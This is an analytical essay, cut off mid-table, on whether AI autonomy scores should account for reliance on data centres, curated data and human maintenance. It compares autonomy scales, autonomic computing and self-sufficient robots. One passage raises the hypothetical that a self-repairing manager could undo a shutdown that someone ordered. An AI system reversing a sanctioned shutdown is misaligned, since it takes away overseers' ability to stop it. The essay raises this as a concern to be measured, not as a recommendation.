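# Should dependence on data centres, curated data and human maintenance lower an AI system's autonomy score?

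## What autonomy scores count and what they leave out

An autonomy score rates how far a system operates without people, as a level, an index or a number. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, and cars, surgical robots and drones now have their own. In the last few years researchers have added scales for AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as running code or browsing the web. Developers and regulators want the scores mainly for oversight, since the more a system does by itself, the more carefully someone should check it before use and watch it afterwards.

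Nearly all of these scores count how much a person takes part in the work but leave out what people do to keep the machine able to work. It is an open question whether an AI system should score lower for depending on data centres, on curated data (training material that people have selected, cleaned, labelled or written for the purpose) or on human maintenance (work people do to keep a deployed system running, from restarting software to replacing parts).

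A developer might ask a coding agent to move a program from one database to another, then go to meetings. For several hours the agent reads and edits files, runs the tests and fixes what fails, without asking anyone anything. By a common measure, this is a lot of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of exchanges between people and agents, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, now works on its own for longer than it used to.

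During those same hours, people and equipment in the data centre keep the agent running. The model, meaning the trained network alone, runs on processors that a utility company powers and a cooling plant keeps from overheating. A technician swaps a dead power supply, and an on-call engineer restarts a serving program that has hung. The agent does none of this work, and it would stop at once without power. It can handle a database migration partly because people wrote, sorted and graded material for its training. So one observer can call the agent highly autonomous and another can call it helplessly dependent without either getting the facts wrong.

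### Self-directedness and self-sufficiency

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two senses of "autonomy". The first is self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself. French speakers use this sense when they call an elderly person *autonome*, meaning that she can live independently. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which is the sense used when a political district is called an "autonomous region".

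Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can exist without each other. A province can pass its own laws while importing all its electricity, and a monastery can grow all its own food while taking every order from its superiors. Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two properties for machines on a square and describe the problem at each corner. A machine low on both is a burden to its operators. Giving a machine much freedom when it has too little ability to cope is over-trust. Giving a capable machine too little freedom is under-reliance, and their example is the early Mars rovers. NASA did not fully use the rovers' capacities for autonomous action. Because failure would have been very expensive, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. When a machine is high on both, the people around it may still not understand what it is doing.

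The essay uses "self-sufficiency" in two senses. Its definition is about taking care of oneself, but in the diagram the word mostly means being competent enough for the situation. A rover that can pick a safe path between rocks is self-sufficient in that wider sense even if it can do nothing about a broken wheel. The coding agent is also self-sufficient only in the wider sense, because it is very good at its task but cannot restart its own server. Dependence on data centres and technicians concerns the narrower sense, operational self-sufficiency, which is the ability to find faults in oneself, manage resources and recover from failures.

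The older literature also drew the line between self-directedness and self-sufficiency differently. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Brainov and Hexmoor, who measured autonomy as an agent's independence from its social group *or its physical environment*, and class this as self-directedness. A power supply is surely part of the physical environment. Anyone who borrows the distinction therefore has to say where upkeep belongs, and this report puts it under self-sufficiency.

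### What three recent scores count

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

1. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent, and can take over at any time.
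3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear or a consequential step that needs a signature.
5. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

To show that the autonomy level is a choice, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels. The model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the rules about when the agent must involve the user change. A very capable agent can therefore be at level 1, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its task is simple enough.

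The score depends heavily on the definition of "user". Feng and colleagues define it as whoever, human or AI, issues the initial request for the agent's services. The developer in the opening example is a user. The technician with the power supply and the people who labelled the training data are not, so nothing they do can move the agent off level 5. At level 4, the obstacles that bring in the user include a failure state that stops the work from continuing. Restarting the crashed software therefore counts as user involvement if the developer does it but not if an employee of the hosting company does, even though the act is the same and the agent is equally helpless.

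The test that Feng and colleagues propose also leaves out the work of keeping the machines running. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, a standby user helps, at first only with approvals and rejections, then with advice, then with more, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. The standby user records all this help, but someone else keeps the test machines running, so that work isn't recorded.

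In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents by reading their code, without running them. They rated ten applications built on or closely tied to AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes concern the agent's impact (the actions it can take and the environment it can reach), and three concern oversight (how the developer has arranged the interactions between agents, whether a human is in the loop, and whether anyone can see what is going on). The human-in-the-loop rating depends largely on one setting in the code, which tells an agent to seek human input always, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest grade on this attribute, which is for agents that never consult the user.

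Three researchers did the rating and agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.65 for the human in the loop but only 0.30 for actions. So user involvement is one of the easier things to judge from the code, which may partly explain why people who build scores keep using it.

In this scheme, access to infrastructure raises an agent's autonomy score rather than lowering it. An agent gets the lower grade for environment if its memory, computing power and internet access are limited, and the higher one if it can freely use the local machine and the internet. An agent that may draw on more of other people's hardware is therefore rated more autonomous. This makes sense for Cihon and colleagues' purpose, which is to gauge how much harm an agent could do unsupervised, but a measure of self-sufficiency should score such access the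 opposite way. They concede that reading code may miss hidden dependencies, such as a need for outside data sources or a working network, that would affect an agent's autonomy in real operation. They leave for future work the question of what an agent falls back on when something fails in deployment.

The most explicit recent formula comes from research on supply chains. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, break a system's work into executable tasks and compute an Autonomy Score, $AS$:

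$$AS = w_1\,IR + w_2\,(1 - CR), \qquad IR = \frac{N_I}{N}, \qquad CR = \frac{N_C}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of executable tasks. The Initiative Rate, $IR$, is $N_I/N$, where $N_I$ is the number of tasks the system generated for itself by planning and breaking goals down. The Consultation Rate, $CR$, is $N_C/N$, where $N_C$ is the number of tasks on which the system had to consult an outside decision-maker for knowledge, preferences, validation or approval. The evaluator chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

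Suppose the coding agent's migration consists of 40 tasks. The developer specified 4, and the agent devised the other 36 and consulted her on 2. Then $IR = 0.9$ and $CR = 0.05$, and with equal weights $AS = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.925$. Now suppose technicians stepped in six times during the afternoon to keep the servers running. $N$, $N_I$ and $N_C$ don't change, so the score is still 0.925.

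Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order stock without knowing future demand. Language-model agents ran all four firms. In each of 240 runs, the researchers varied the instructions to one firm's agent, from leaving every decision to the user to working without user input, and kept the other three at a middle setting. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. The differences came from a few lines of instructions rather than any change in hardware, as one would expect of a measure of self-directedness.

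The simulated user in these runs was a short function that approved every request, so a consultation lowered the score even though the answer could never be no. The formula therefore counts requests, which differ from interventions in the strict sense, meaning acts by a person without which the system would have stopped or failed. An agent could ask for approval forty times without ever needing it, or ask for nothing all day but need six restarts to keep running. Trumpler and colleagues say that the score does not measure intelligence, reasoning quality or performance, and their results support this. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect at the other two firms.

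### Looking for a scale that counts upkeep

Three scores are a small sample. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) surveys a wider range of the criteria, metrics and benchmarks that researchers use for agents. It groups them under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time).

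Four autonomy scales, including one by Feng and colleagues, all measure human involvement in decisions, and none lowers a system's score for depending on infrastructure, curated data or maintenance. Morris and colleagues (2023) grade an AI by its role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. The OECD's scale depends on whether a human must approve an action, may step in to stop it, or has no part in it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation and grades an agent by how much it can do without a principal (the person or people it acts for) directing or overseeing it.

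Some measures elsewhere in the survey come closer:

- *Fault robustness*, which Lassiter and Bent place under environmental interaction, is an agent's accuracy when testers deliberately cause tool timeouts and error messages, divided by its accuracy in normal conditions and capped at 1. It shows whether the agent can cope while a service is down. Whether it could bring the service back is another matter.
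- *Cost* measures count tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls and delay. They record how much an agent consumes and are indifferent to who supplies it.
- *Multi-step task resilience* is the share of longer tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from early errors or ambiguities. The errors are errors in the task, such as a wrong turn in a plan.
- *Human intervention rate*, one of the safety metrics, is how often a supervisor must approve, undo or correct something. This looks most like human maintenance, but the supervisor is minding the agent's actions and not its hardware.

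The survey defines agent architecture as a system's hardware, software and data infrastructure, but under that heading it compares deliberative, reactive and hybrid styles of reasoning.

The survey does not cover every published scale and concentrates on AI agents, so it may have missed a robotics scale that counts this kind of dependence. But Cihon and colleagues also tabulate scales from other fields, including driving and medical robots, and the pattern is much the same. The levels are defined by who decides, who supervises, what actions are available to the system or how long a task it can manage. The American standards institute NIST, in its guidance on unmanned vehicles, adds the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. Environmental difficulty includes conditions such as rough terrain, but not whether the vehicle relies on people to charge its batteries.

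At least two accounts of autonomy seem to leave out dependence on infrastructure and maintenance deliberately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of certain external constraints, and positive freedom, which they gloss as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. "Assistance" could easily include human maintenance, but they settle on the capacity to act without external direction or control, which leaves maintenance out. Cihon and colleagues distinguish "constitutive" autonomy, which concerns self-actualisation, from "behavioural" autonomy, which concerns a capacity for interactions, and choose a form of the behavioural kind because regulators use it. Both teams wanted tools for governing what agents decide. Anyone who wants dependence to lower the score has to argue that it belongs there, since these teams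 don't seem to have overlooked it.

### Three kinds of dependence

The dependences themselves differ in when they arise and in who meets the need.

| Dependence | When it arises | Who supplies the need |
|---|---|---|
| Curated data | Before use, while developers train the model | Writers, labellers and graders, and the engineers who select and clean the material |
| Infrastructure (computers, power, cooling, networks) | During use, without a break | Data-centre operators, electricity and network companies |
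| Human maintenance | Mainly between uses, and whenever something fails | Technicians and on-call engineers |

How soon the loss of a support affects an AI system depends on when the system needs it. A coding agent stops as soon as the power fails. If the technicians walk out, it keeps running until the first fault that needs one of them, which might be hours or weeks later. If the labellers quit, the current model keeps working as before, and only its successor is affected.

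These boundaries are less sharp than a table makes them look. A hosted model serves many people at once, so the time between one customer's uses is time when another customer is using it. Developers also bring in curated data again whenever they retrain the model. Some dependences involve people less directly than others. Electricity reaches the processors through equipment that mostly runs itself, whereas a label on a training example may come straight from a person's judgement. This difference matters for a score of how far a system operates *without people*. If a data centre ran for a year with nobody inside, the agent would still depend on it as infrastructure, but its dependence on human maintenance would have shrunk to almost nothing.

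The supplier may also be the user. A hobbyist who runs a small model on a home computer pays for the electricity, cleans the fan and restarts the machine when it freezes. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, those restarts could lower the agent's autonomy level, although the same restarts in a commercial data centre would not.

### Four systems compared

A thermostat, a warehouse robot, the hosted coding agent and a distant spacecraft show how far the two senses of autonomy can pull apart.

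Bradshaw and colleagues credit the thermostat with an admirable degree of self-direction and self-sufficiency, within its tiny task and until it drifts out of calibration. It switches the heating on and off without anyone's permission, and it may need a person only once in several years. But it can't detect its own drift, and a household model would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. It seems self-sufficient largely because it needs so little, rather than because it can meet its own needs.

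An ordinary warehouse robot has little self-directedness, because central software determines which shelf it fetches and which route it takes. It drives itself to a charger when its battery runs low, and it stops and raises an alarm when a wheel jams, but a person then has to free the wheel. Its self-sufficiency is modest, but still greater than the coding agent's.

The *coding agent* is nearly the opposite of the robot. It chooses its own steps for hours within a task the developer chose, but it does nothing to supply its own power or cooling or to maintain its hardware. This placement counts only the agent and its model as the system, excluding the data centre and its staff. An evaluator who included them would get a different answer. Part of the dispute is over whether they belong to the system or only to its deployment, meaning the particular machines and support used to run the model.

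A distant spacecraft has to be highly self-sufficient after launch because no one can bring it spare parts. People on the ground decide how self-directed it is. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct spacecraft without human involvement, because a signal to Earth and back takes too long when something urgent goes wrong. The early Mars rovers were also too far away to repair, but engineers micromanaged them.

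Ranking these four on a single ladder means deciding whether the coding agent goes above or below the warehouse robot, and no fact about either machine settles that. One of Bradshaw and colleagues' objections to levels of autonomy in general is that they are not consistently ordinal, because a single capability in a single situation can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness. They draw on a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board, which recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its debate over definitions of levels. The task force argued that a mission consists of many changing functions, often running at the same time, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently. The coding agent's work is also divided differently by function if it can edit files freely but must wait for a signature before it touches the live database.

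The remaining complaints are that autonomy levels lump different kinds of work together, ignore context, make simultaneous activity look sequential, neglect teamwork and usability, and give designers little guidance. Several of these are problems for using levels to plan how to build a machine, and matter less for a score that only describes a finished one. The objection about order does apply to such a score, and it would be stronger if dependence on data centres started to lower the score. If the coding agent lost enough points for relying on servers and technicians, it would fall to the same level as the warehouse robot, and a reader who saw only the level could not tell which of them needs supervision and which needs maintenance.

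## The argument that looking after oneself is a separate dimension of autonomy

If a coding agent and a warehouse robot can land on the same level for opposite reasons, one remedy is to give upkeep a value of its own. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Taking care of oneself is part of what "autonomy" means.
2. Two systems can differ in how well they take care of themselves while being equally self-directed.
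3. The difference matters to the people who use autonomy scores.
4. An autonomy score that leaves self-care out is therefore incomplete.

If the first premise fails, self-care may still be a useful property, but it should be measured separately from autonomy, like speed or price. If the second fails, measuring self-care adds nothing to a measure of self-directedness. If the third fails, nobody has a reason to measure it. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because showing that a score is incomplete doesn't show that dependence should lower the total, or by how much.

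### What taking care of oneself involves

Operational self-sufficiency consists of three abilities.

- *Self-diagnosis* is a system's ability to detect, through its own monitoring, that part of it is not working properly, and to identify which part and what is wrong with it. A coding agent that finds a bug in the program it is writing has not diagnosed itself, because the bug is in its work.
- *Resource management* is the ability to keep everything the system cannot run without above the level at which it would stop, either by rationing what it has or by obtaining more.
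- *Recovery* is the ability to return to normal working after a fault without an intervention, whether by repairing the faulty part, replacing it or working around it.

IEEE's *Self Maintenance*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, covers similar ground but requires only that no person has to *initiate or direct* the recovery. Suppose a server detects a bad disk in slot 7 and sends a technician to replace it. The server has initiated and directed its own recovery, although a person replaced the disk. Under the stricter definition, it gets credit for the diagnosis but not for the recovery, because it would have failed without the technician.

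For resources, robotics has the most exact definition. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, calls a resource essential if the agent dies whenever its level drops below some threshold. A self-sufficient agent satisfies its demand for all essential resources at every moment, over an extended period, in a given environment. In symbols, its resource levels must meet this condition:

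$$r_i(t) \ge \theta_i \quad \text{for every essential resource } i \text{ and every time } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T$$

Here $r_i(t)$ is the level of resource $i$ at time $t$, $\theta_i$ is the threshold for that resource, and $T$ is the length of the period. A high average level is not enough, because a robot whose battery goes flat once is stranded. Ieropoulos, who works on robots that draw their energy from their surroundings, describes the same requirement as never running up an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource.

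The phrase "in a given environment" matters because the choice of environment can make a system look self-sufficient. Wawerla points out that a solar-powered robot in the arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient. A hosted coding agent could look self-sufficient too, if its environment is a data centre where people keep the power on. To measure independence from people, an evaluator has to choose an environment in which people do not supply the resource.

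### A dying disk under a running agent

Software engineers have worked on these abilities for a quarter of a century under the name *autonomic computing*. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and repair. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that systems should manage themselves while administrators set only high-level objectives. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts things like heart rate and digestion. Huebscher and McCann remark in their survey of the field that without this system, people would be constantly busy adapting their bodies to their needs.

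The design pairs a *managed element*, such as a disk, server or database, with an *autonomic manager*. The manager is a program that loops through four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, such as a list of spare servers. Suppose the disk the coding agent relies on starts to fail halfway through the database migration.

| Step | What the manager does | Where a person usually steps in |
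|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects the disk's error counts and response times, along with the server's logs | An engineer receives an alert or looks at a dashboard |
| Analyse | Works out whether the disk is failing or is only full or busy, running an extra read test if necessary | The engineer compares the logs and makes the diagnosis |
| Plan | Picks a remedy that the administrators' rules allow, such as pausing the agent between two edits and moving its files to a healthy server | The engineer chooses the remedy or approves it |
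| Execute | Moves the files, checks the copies and restarts the agent | A technician pulls out the dead disk and fits a new one |

If all goes well, the developer notices a pause of a few minutes. An ordinary program can be the manager, so none of this needs the agent's language model. Whether the *agent* recovered by itself therefore depends on whether the evaluator has declared that program part of the system.

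Even in Kephart and Chess's vision, people do some of the repairs. Their manager matches its diagnosis against known software patches, installs the right one and tests again, but it alerts a human programmer if no patch exists. They also describe an upgrade to an accounting system that goes wrong. The system goes back to the old version at once, so users have their service back long before anyone repairs the fault. It then works out which of three suspect modules is to blame and sends a problem ticket to a developer, who fixes the module.

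The disk is a similar case. The agent keeps running, but the data centre has one fewer working machine. If there are five spares and one machine fails every two months, the sixth failure will stop the agent about a year after the technicians leave. Moving to spare hardware uses up a stock that only people refill, so a system can recover from every failure for months and still depend on human maintenance.

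Kephart and Chess expected self-management to mature in stages. At first, automated functions only collect information for human administrators. Later they suggest actions, and once people trust them enough, they make and carry out lower-level decisions, leaving people with fewer and broader ones. For the dying disk, this means automating monitoring first, then analysis and planning, then execution. These stages closely resemble the user roles in the autonomy levels by Feng and colleagues, except that the administrator's role is the one that shrinks. A system can therefore have one level for its task and another for its upkeep. The coding agent could be at the top level for the migration while the software around it only draws graphs for an engineer.

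### Whether self-care is part of the meaning of autonomy

Everyday usage supports the first premise. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) cites a common-language definition of autonomy as the ability not to depend on others. Boyle uses the word the same way in *Academic insight*, an engineer's column on "free range" robots. He says most mobile robots depend on human handlers for instruction or, more importantly, for power, and that this limits their autonomy.

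Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government rather than looking after oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, for example, describes each autonomous agent as a law to itself. In this sense, a woman who needs carers to wash and feed her can be fully autonomous if she runs her own life. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that existing terms are better for every distinction roboticists use the word to make. It finds one underlying notion, making one's own laws, in fields as different as biology, ethics and law. If that is what the word means, the first premise is false.

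Wawerla also distinguishes self-sufficiency from autonomy, but he thinks a high degree of autonomy requires self-sufficiency. In his view, an agent is more autonomous the less others can control it. He quotes David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour and robots and held that outsiders cannot learn enough about an autonomous agent to control it. Wawerla's example of self-sufficiency without much autonomy is the Mars Exploration Rovers, which collected their own solar energy but moved only on orders from Earth. He argues that a robot that relies on a human operator for fuel can't be highly autonomous, because the operator can use that reliance to control it.

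This argument works best when the supplier can influence what a system does by threatening to withhold fuel. An electricity company can stop the coding agent but can't tell it which files to edit, so the agent's dependence allows some kinds of control without putting anyone in control of its work. Wawerla's link therefore shows only that self-care can protect autonomy without being part of it, which is a weaker claim than the first premise.

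### Robots that feed themselves and cells that make themselves

Much of the robotics work on self-sufficiency goes back to a thought experiment by Masanao Toda. His "Fungus Eater" is a mining robot on a distant planet that has to keep itself fuelled as well as do its job. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied this cycle of working and refuelling. Wawerla (2008) describes their rule for the cycle as simple, based on deficit (how much energy the robot lacks) and cue (a sign that fuel is available). The robot has to get refuelling right the first time, because it can't learn from a fatal mistake.

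A few machines have gone some way towards feeding themselves. EcoBot-II ran on microbial fuel cells, which turn organic matter such as sugar, fruit or dead flies into electricity. Melhuish (2006) reports that it ran for 12 days in endurance tests while it moved towards light, measured the temperature and sent its readings by radio about every 14 minutes. Antonio Chella, a commentator in a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), calls this "energetic autonomy" and says the robot searched for insects. Melhuish does not list catching flies among its tasks, though, and a robot that can digest food still depends on people if they have to supply it. Chella's other example, which is closer to self-diagnosis, is a starfish-shaped robot by Bongard and colleagues that made random movements to build a model of its own body and updated the model when the body was damaged.

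Theoretical biology has a more demanding concept of autonomy. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) separates *behavioural* autonomy, a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment, from *constitutive* autonomy, which belongs to systems that produce and maintain themselves, as a living cell does by making its own parts. Froese and colleagues find that many systems meet the behavioural criteria almost trivially, and one of the writers they cite puts humans and thermostats in the same class. The constitutive criterion is too strict, since it excludes all current robots on the grounds that a robot's existence doesn't depend on what it does. A server likewise remains intact after a month switched off, whereas an animal soon dies if its metabolism stops.

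Froese and colleagues propose treating the two as separate dimensions of autonomy, which is a clear precedent for this argument. However, the biologist Francisco Varela held that a system either produces itself or does not. On that view every server and robot scores zero, so the dimension is useless for comparing them. Froese and colleagues also cite Mark Bickhard, for whom an autonomous system actively contributes to its own persistence, and can do so in different ways and to different degrees. Operational self-sufficiency fits Bickhard's version, because a server that moves its work off a failing disk contributes something to its own persistence, even though it can't manufacture disks. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, similarly defines a form of behavioural autonomy as keeping essential variables within viable limits, and separates this from the metabolic work of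 building a body.

Because "autonomy" has so many meanings, the first premise can't rest on what the word means in general. Cristiano Castelfranchi, another commentator in Duch and colleagues' collection, argues that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous *from* something and *with respect to* something. An agent can be autonomous for planning but not for permissions, or for one resource but not another. An autonomy score already specifies part of this relation, because it measures how far a system operates without people. A system that would stop unless a technician replaced a disk depends on a person, so the first premise is true for this kind of score, though it would be false for a score of self-government.

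### Self-care in designs for AI agents

Two accounts of AI agents treat some form of self-care as a mark of autonomy. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgason (2012) compare cognitive architectures, which are designs for complete artificial minds, on real-time operation, learning, meta-learning (improving how the system learns) and resource management. They imagine a robot exploring places as different as Mars and the Amazon with limited energy, processing capacity and time. A washing machine, by contrast, is only automatic, even though nobody has to touch it once it starts.

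In the comparison itself, "resource management" mostly means attention, the ability to decide which information to process when there is too much of it. Ymir, a design for agents that hold face-to-face conversations, gets a "yes" with reservations because it can switch off some of its modules. ACT-R and Soar, two of the best-known architectures, get a "no" because a shortage of resources doesn't change how they work. The comparison no longer considers energy, and the robot's body is outside the framework. Thórisson and Helgason do consider uptime, meaning whether a system can run constantly or needs time offline, but they put it under real-time operation. Their review is therefore a precedent for counting how a system rations its resources, but not who supplies them.

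A more recent account is explicit about upkeep. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that an agent must take care of itself as well as react to the outside world. He distinguishes an agent's goals from its *operating conditions*, the internal states it must maintain in order to pursue any goals at all. For a self-driving car these include a charged battery, working brakes and software free of glitches. There are four kinds of operating condition:

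- *Survival* conditions concern resources such as energy, memory and computation, and physical integrity.
- *Safety and security* conditions concern internal failures and attacks.
- *Self-fulfilment* conditions concern the ability to adapt and improve, for example by replacing an out-of-date map.
- *Social recognition* conditions concern whether other agents still accept the agent as reliable.

In Sifakis's design, a *reactive* module handles the outside world and a *proactive* module monitors the agent itself. If the battery runs low, the proactive module lists goals that would fix this, such as recharging at station A, recharging at station B or replacing the battery. It keeps those that are feasible and permitted, and passes the most useful one to the reactive module. If no goal is left, the agent forms no intention to fix the problem. A coding agent with a failing disk would be in that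 position if it had no permission to move to another server.

Sifakis says that most agent architectures support only reactive behaviour, which is enough for simple tasks but not for full autonomy. His proposed design is theoretical, and he reports no experiment that tests it. Self-care in this design differs from operational self-sufficiency because it includes self-fulfilment and social recognition, which go well beyond staying in working order, and because its remedies may involve people. For example, a delivery robot with faulty sensors can restore its standing by asking for a diagnostic check or for human verification of its deliveries. Sifakis ties degrees of autonomy to how rich the agent's set of goals is. He requires self-care for full autonomy but offers no scale for it.

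A commenter on an online forum goes further. Responding to a proposed test definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that compares an AI with a well-educated adult, the commenter wants to add self-direction to its list of abilities. The commenter thinks an AI is too far below human functioning if it waits passively for a prompt or can't keep itself continually operational. Memory accounts for part of this ability, in the commenter's view, but part of it is a separate factor. The commenter compares such an AI with adults who can't start or stop actions without outside input, which supports the point about passivity better than the point about upkeep. The comment is also about general intelligence, so it claims more than the argument about autonomy needs.

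### Whether systems can differ in self-care alone

The simplest test of the second premise is to compare two copies of a coding agent with the same model, instructions and permissions over the developer's files. One runs on a server with an autonomic manager and the other on a server without one. When the disks fail, the first agent resumes on another machine, while the second stops until an engineer arrives. Both choose the same steps and consult the developer equally often, so they are equally self-directed within the task.

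One might reply that this is still a single dimension applied to two jobs. The first copy is self-directed about both its upkeep and its programming, and the second only about its programming. This reply has some merit, since a system needs some authority over itself to do repairs. A manager that must wait for approval before it moves the agent is less self-directed and therefore recovers more slowly.

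But an autonomic manager with the authority to take any action will still fail if it mistakes a broken disk for a busy one, or if there is no healthy server to move to. Loosening the rules would remove the need for approval but wouldn't improve its diagnosis. The second premise therefore holds, though the two properties will probably occur together in practice, because designers have little reason to give a system the means of repair and then forbid it to use them.

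### Who needs to know

Whether the difference matters depends on who is reading the score. It matters a great deal to someone planning to leave a machine where no technician can reach it, which is why, according to IEEE, self-maintenance has a long history in aerospace and military work. It also matters to whoever pays for the technicians. Kephart and Chess note that teams of programmers can need several weeks to diagnose and fix a serious problem at a customer's site.

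The developer with the hosted coding agent has much less reason to care. She wants it running when she needs it, and it makes no difference to her whether software or an engineer restarts the server. Wawerla (2008) makes a related point about robots, whose owners want the most reward from their work and are indifferent to how long the machines last. Owners value a robot's survival only as a means to that reward, whereas an animal has a stake in its own survival.

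Regulators might want the figure for a different reason. A manager that treats every stoppage as a fault will also undo a stoppage that someone ordered, unless it has rules for distinguishing the two. High operational self-sufficiency can therefore reassure the owner of a space probe but worry someone who may need to switch an agent off. Both would want to know about it, and a score of user involvement would not measure it.

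So the third premise is true of some users, and this affects the conclusion. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, says that autonomous systems are, at a minimum, capable of self-direction and self-sufficiency. But his proposed measure compares observed actions, such as a car turning left, with a table of what a human would do. A mechanic could repair the car every night without affecting its score. Pittman also limits his claim about autonomous systems, saying that autonomy extends only to a system's intended function and that people may maintain some functions above it.

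A score can leave out the people who maintain a system without being incomplete, provided that anyone using the score knows about this limit. Feng and colleagues' levels, for example, concern only an agent's user. But a score presented as showing how far a system operates without people is incomplete if it leaves out those who keep the system running.

### Reliability under another name

Engineers already have measures of whether a machine keeps working, and a sceptic may wonder what self-sufficiency adds to them. The usual measure of availability, the share of time for which a system is working, is

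$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Suppose two servers each run for 1,000 hours between failures and are down for one hour each time. Both have an availability of $1000/1001$, or about 99.9 per cent. If one restarts itself and the other waits for an engineer, they are equally available and equally reliable, but only one of them would still be running after the engineer had gone home. Neither figure depends on who does the repair.

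A machine can also be very reliable without being able to recover from failure. Kephart and Chess mention IBM servers with a mean time to failure of several decades, the result of long work on fault tolerance. They call parts that rarely fail "one important aspect" of autonomic computing, and self-healing is another. IEEE similarly distinguishes fault tolerance, which means building a system to survive failures, from self-maintenance, which adds active diagnosis and repair to static redundancy, such as a second disk that holds the same data.

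The sceptic is right that long operation without help proves little by itself. A server that ran untouched for a year may have repaired twenty faults or had none, so its uptime measures reliability rather than self-sufficiency. To assess self-sufficiency, an evaluator has to know which faults occurred and what fixed each one.

### The simple device with a backup battery

Another worry is that very simple machines would score highest. A wall clock with a ten-year battery needs less attention than any AI system, and some measures of autonomy would rate it very highly for that. *Autonomy*, part of an online text on human-robot interaction, describes one such measure, "neglect tolerance", which is how long a person can leave a robot alone, and concedes that it misses the kind of intelligence that Turing had in mind.

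It does much worse on the three abilities. Like the thermostat, it can't detect its own drift. It also can't ration its battery or find another, and it stays off once the battery is flat. A smoke alarm that runs on mains power with a backup battery does a little better. It switches to the battery in a power cut, which is recovery from one kind of fault, and it chirps when the battery is low, which is a simple form of self-diagnosis. But a person still has to change the battery. The alarm would get a high mark only if the evaluator tested nothing except short power cuts. To prevent this, the evaluator has to state which faults and shortages the score covers, and include the ones that people normally have to deal with.

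Some simple devices will still do well, because they have few parts that can fail and most of their faults are easy to fix. This is a problem only if the value is supposed to measure intelligence or overall autonomy. A smoke alarm with a backup battery may well be better than a coding agent at staying in working order, and someone who reads the two values separately won't conclude that it can also do a coding agent's work. If an evaluator added the values together, the alarm's high value for looking after itself could hide how little else it can do.

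## Whether infrastructure belongs to the deployment and not to the intelligence

A backup battery keeps a smoke alarm running, but it doesn't make the alarm any cleverer. One can say the same about a language model and its data centre: the building and its staff affect how people run the model and have no bearing on how intelligent it is. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People can run the same weights on a laptop, in a staffed data centre or on a sealed machine that nobody can reach.
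2. The model's answers are the same on all three machines, so its intelligence is too.
3. Its dependence on staff and buildings differs between the machines.
4. Whatever differs while the intelligence stays the same can't be part of the intelligence.
5. That dependence therefore belongs to the deployment.

Much of the appeal of the view that infrastructure belongs to the deployment comes from a simple test, which is to move the weights and see what changes. If a company moved a model to a data centre with fewer technicians, nobody would say the model had become more intelligent.

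### One model on three machines

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, so its file is 16 gigabytes. Someone copies the file to a laptop, a server in a data centre and a computer in a sealed capsule on the sea floor, which has its own power supply and no cable to the shore. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that the processor reads all the weights to produce each token, so speed depends on how fast the memory delivers them, and that each token in the model's context takes up 130 kilobytes.

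| | Laptop | Data-centre server | Sealed capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 100 GB per second | 3,000 GB per second | 50 GB per second |
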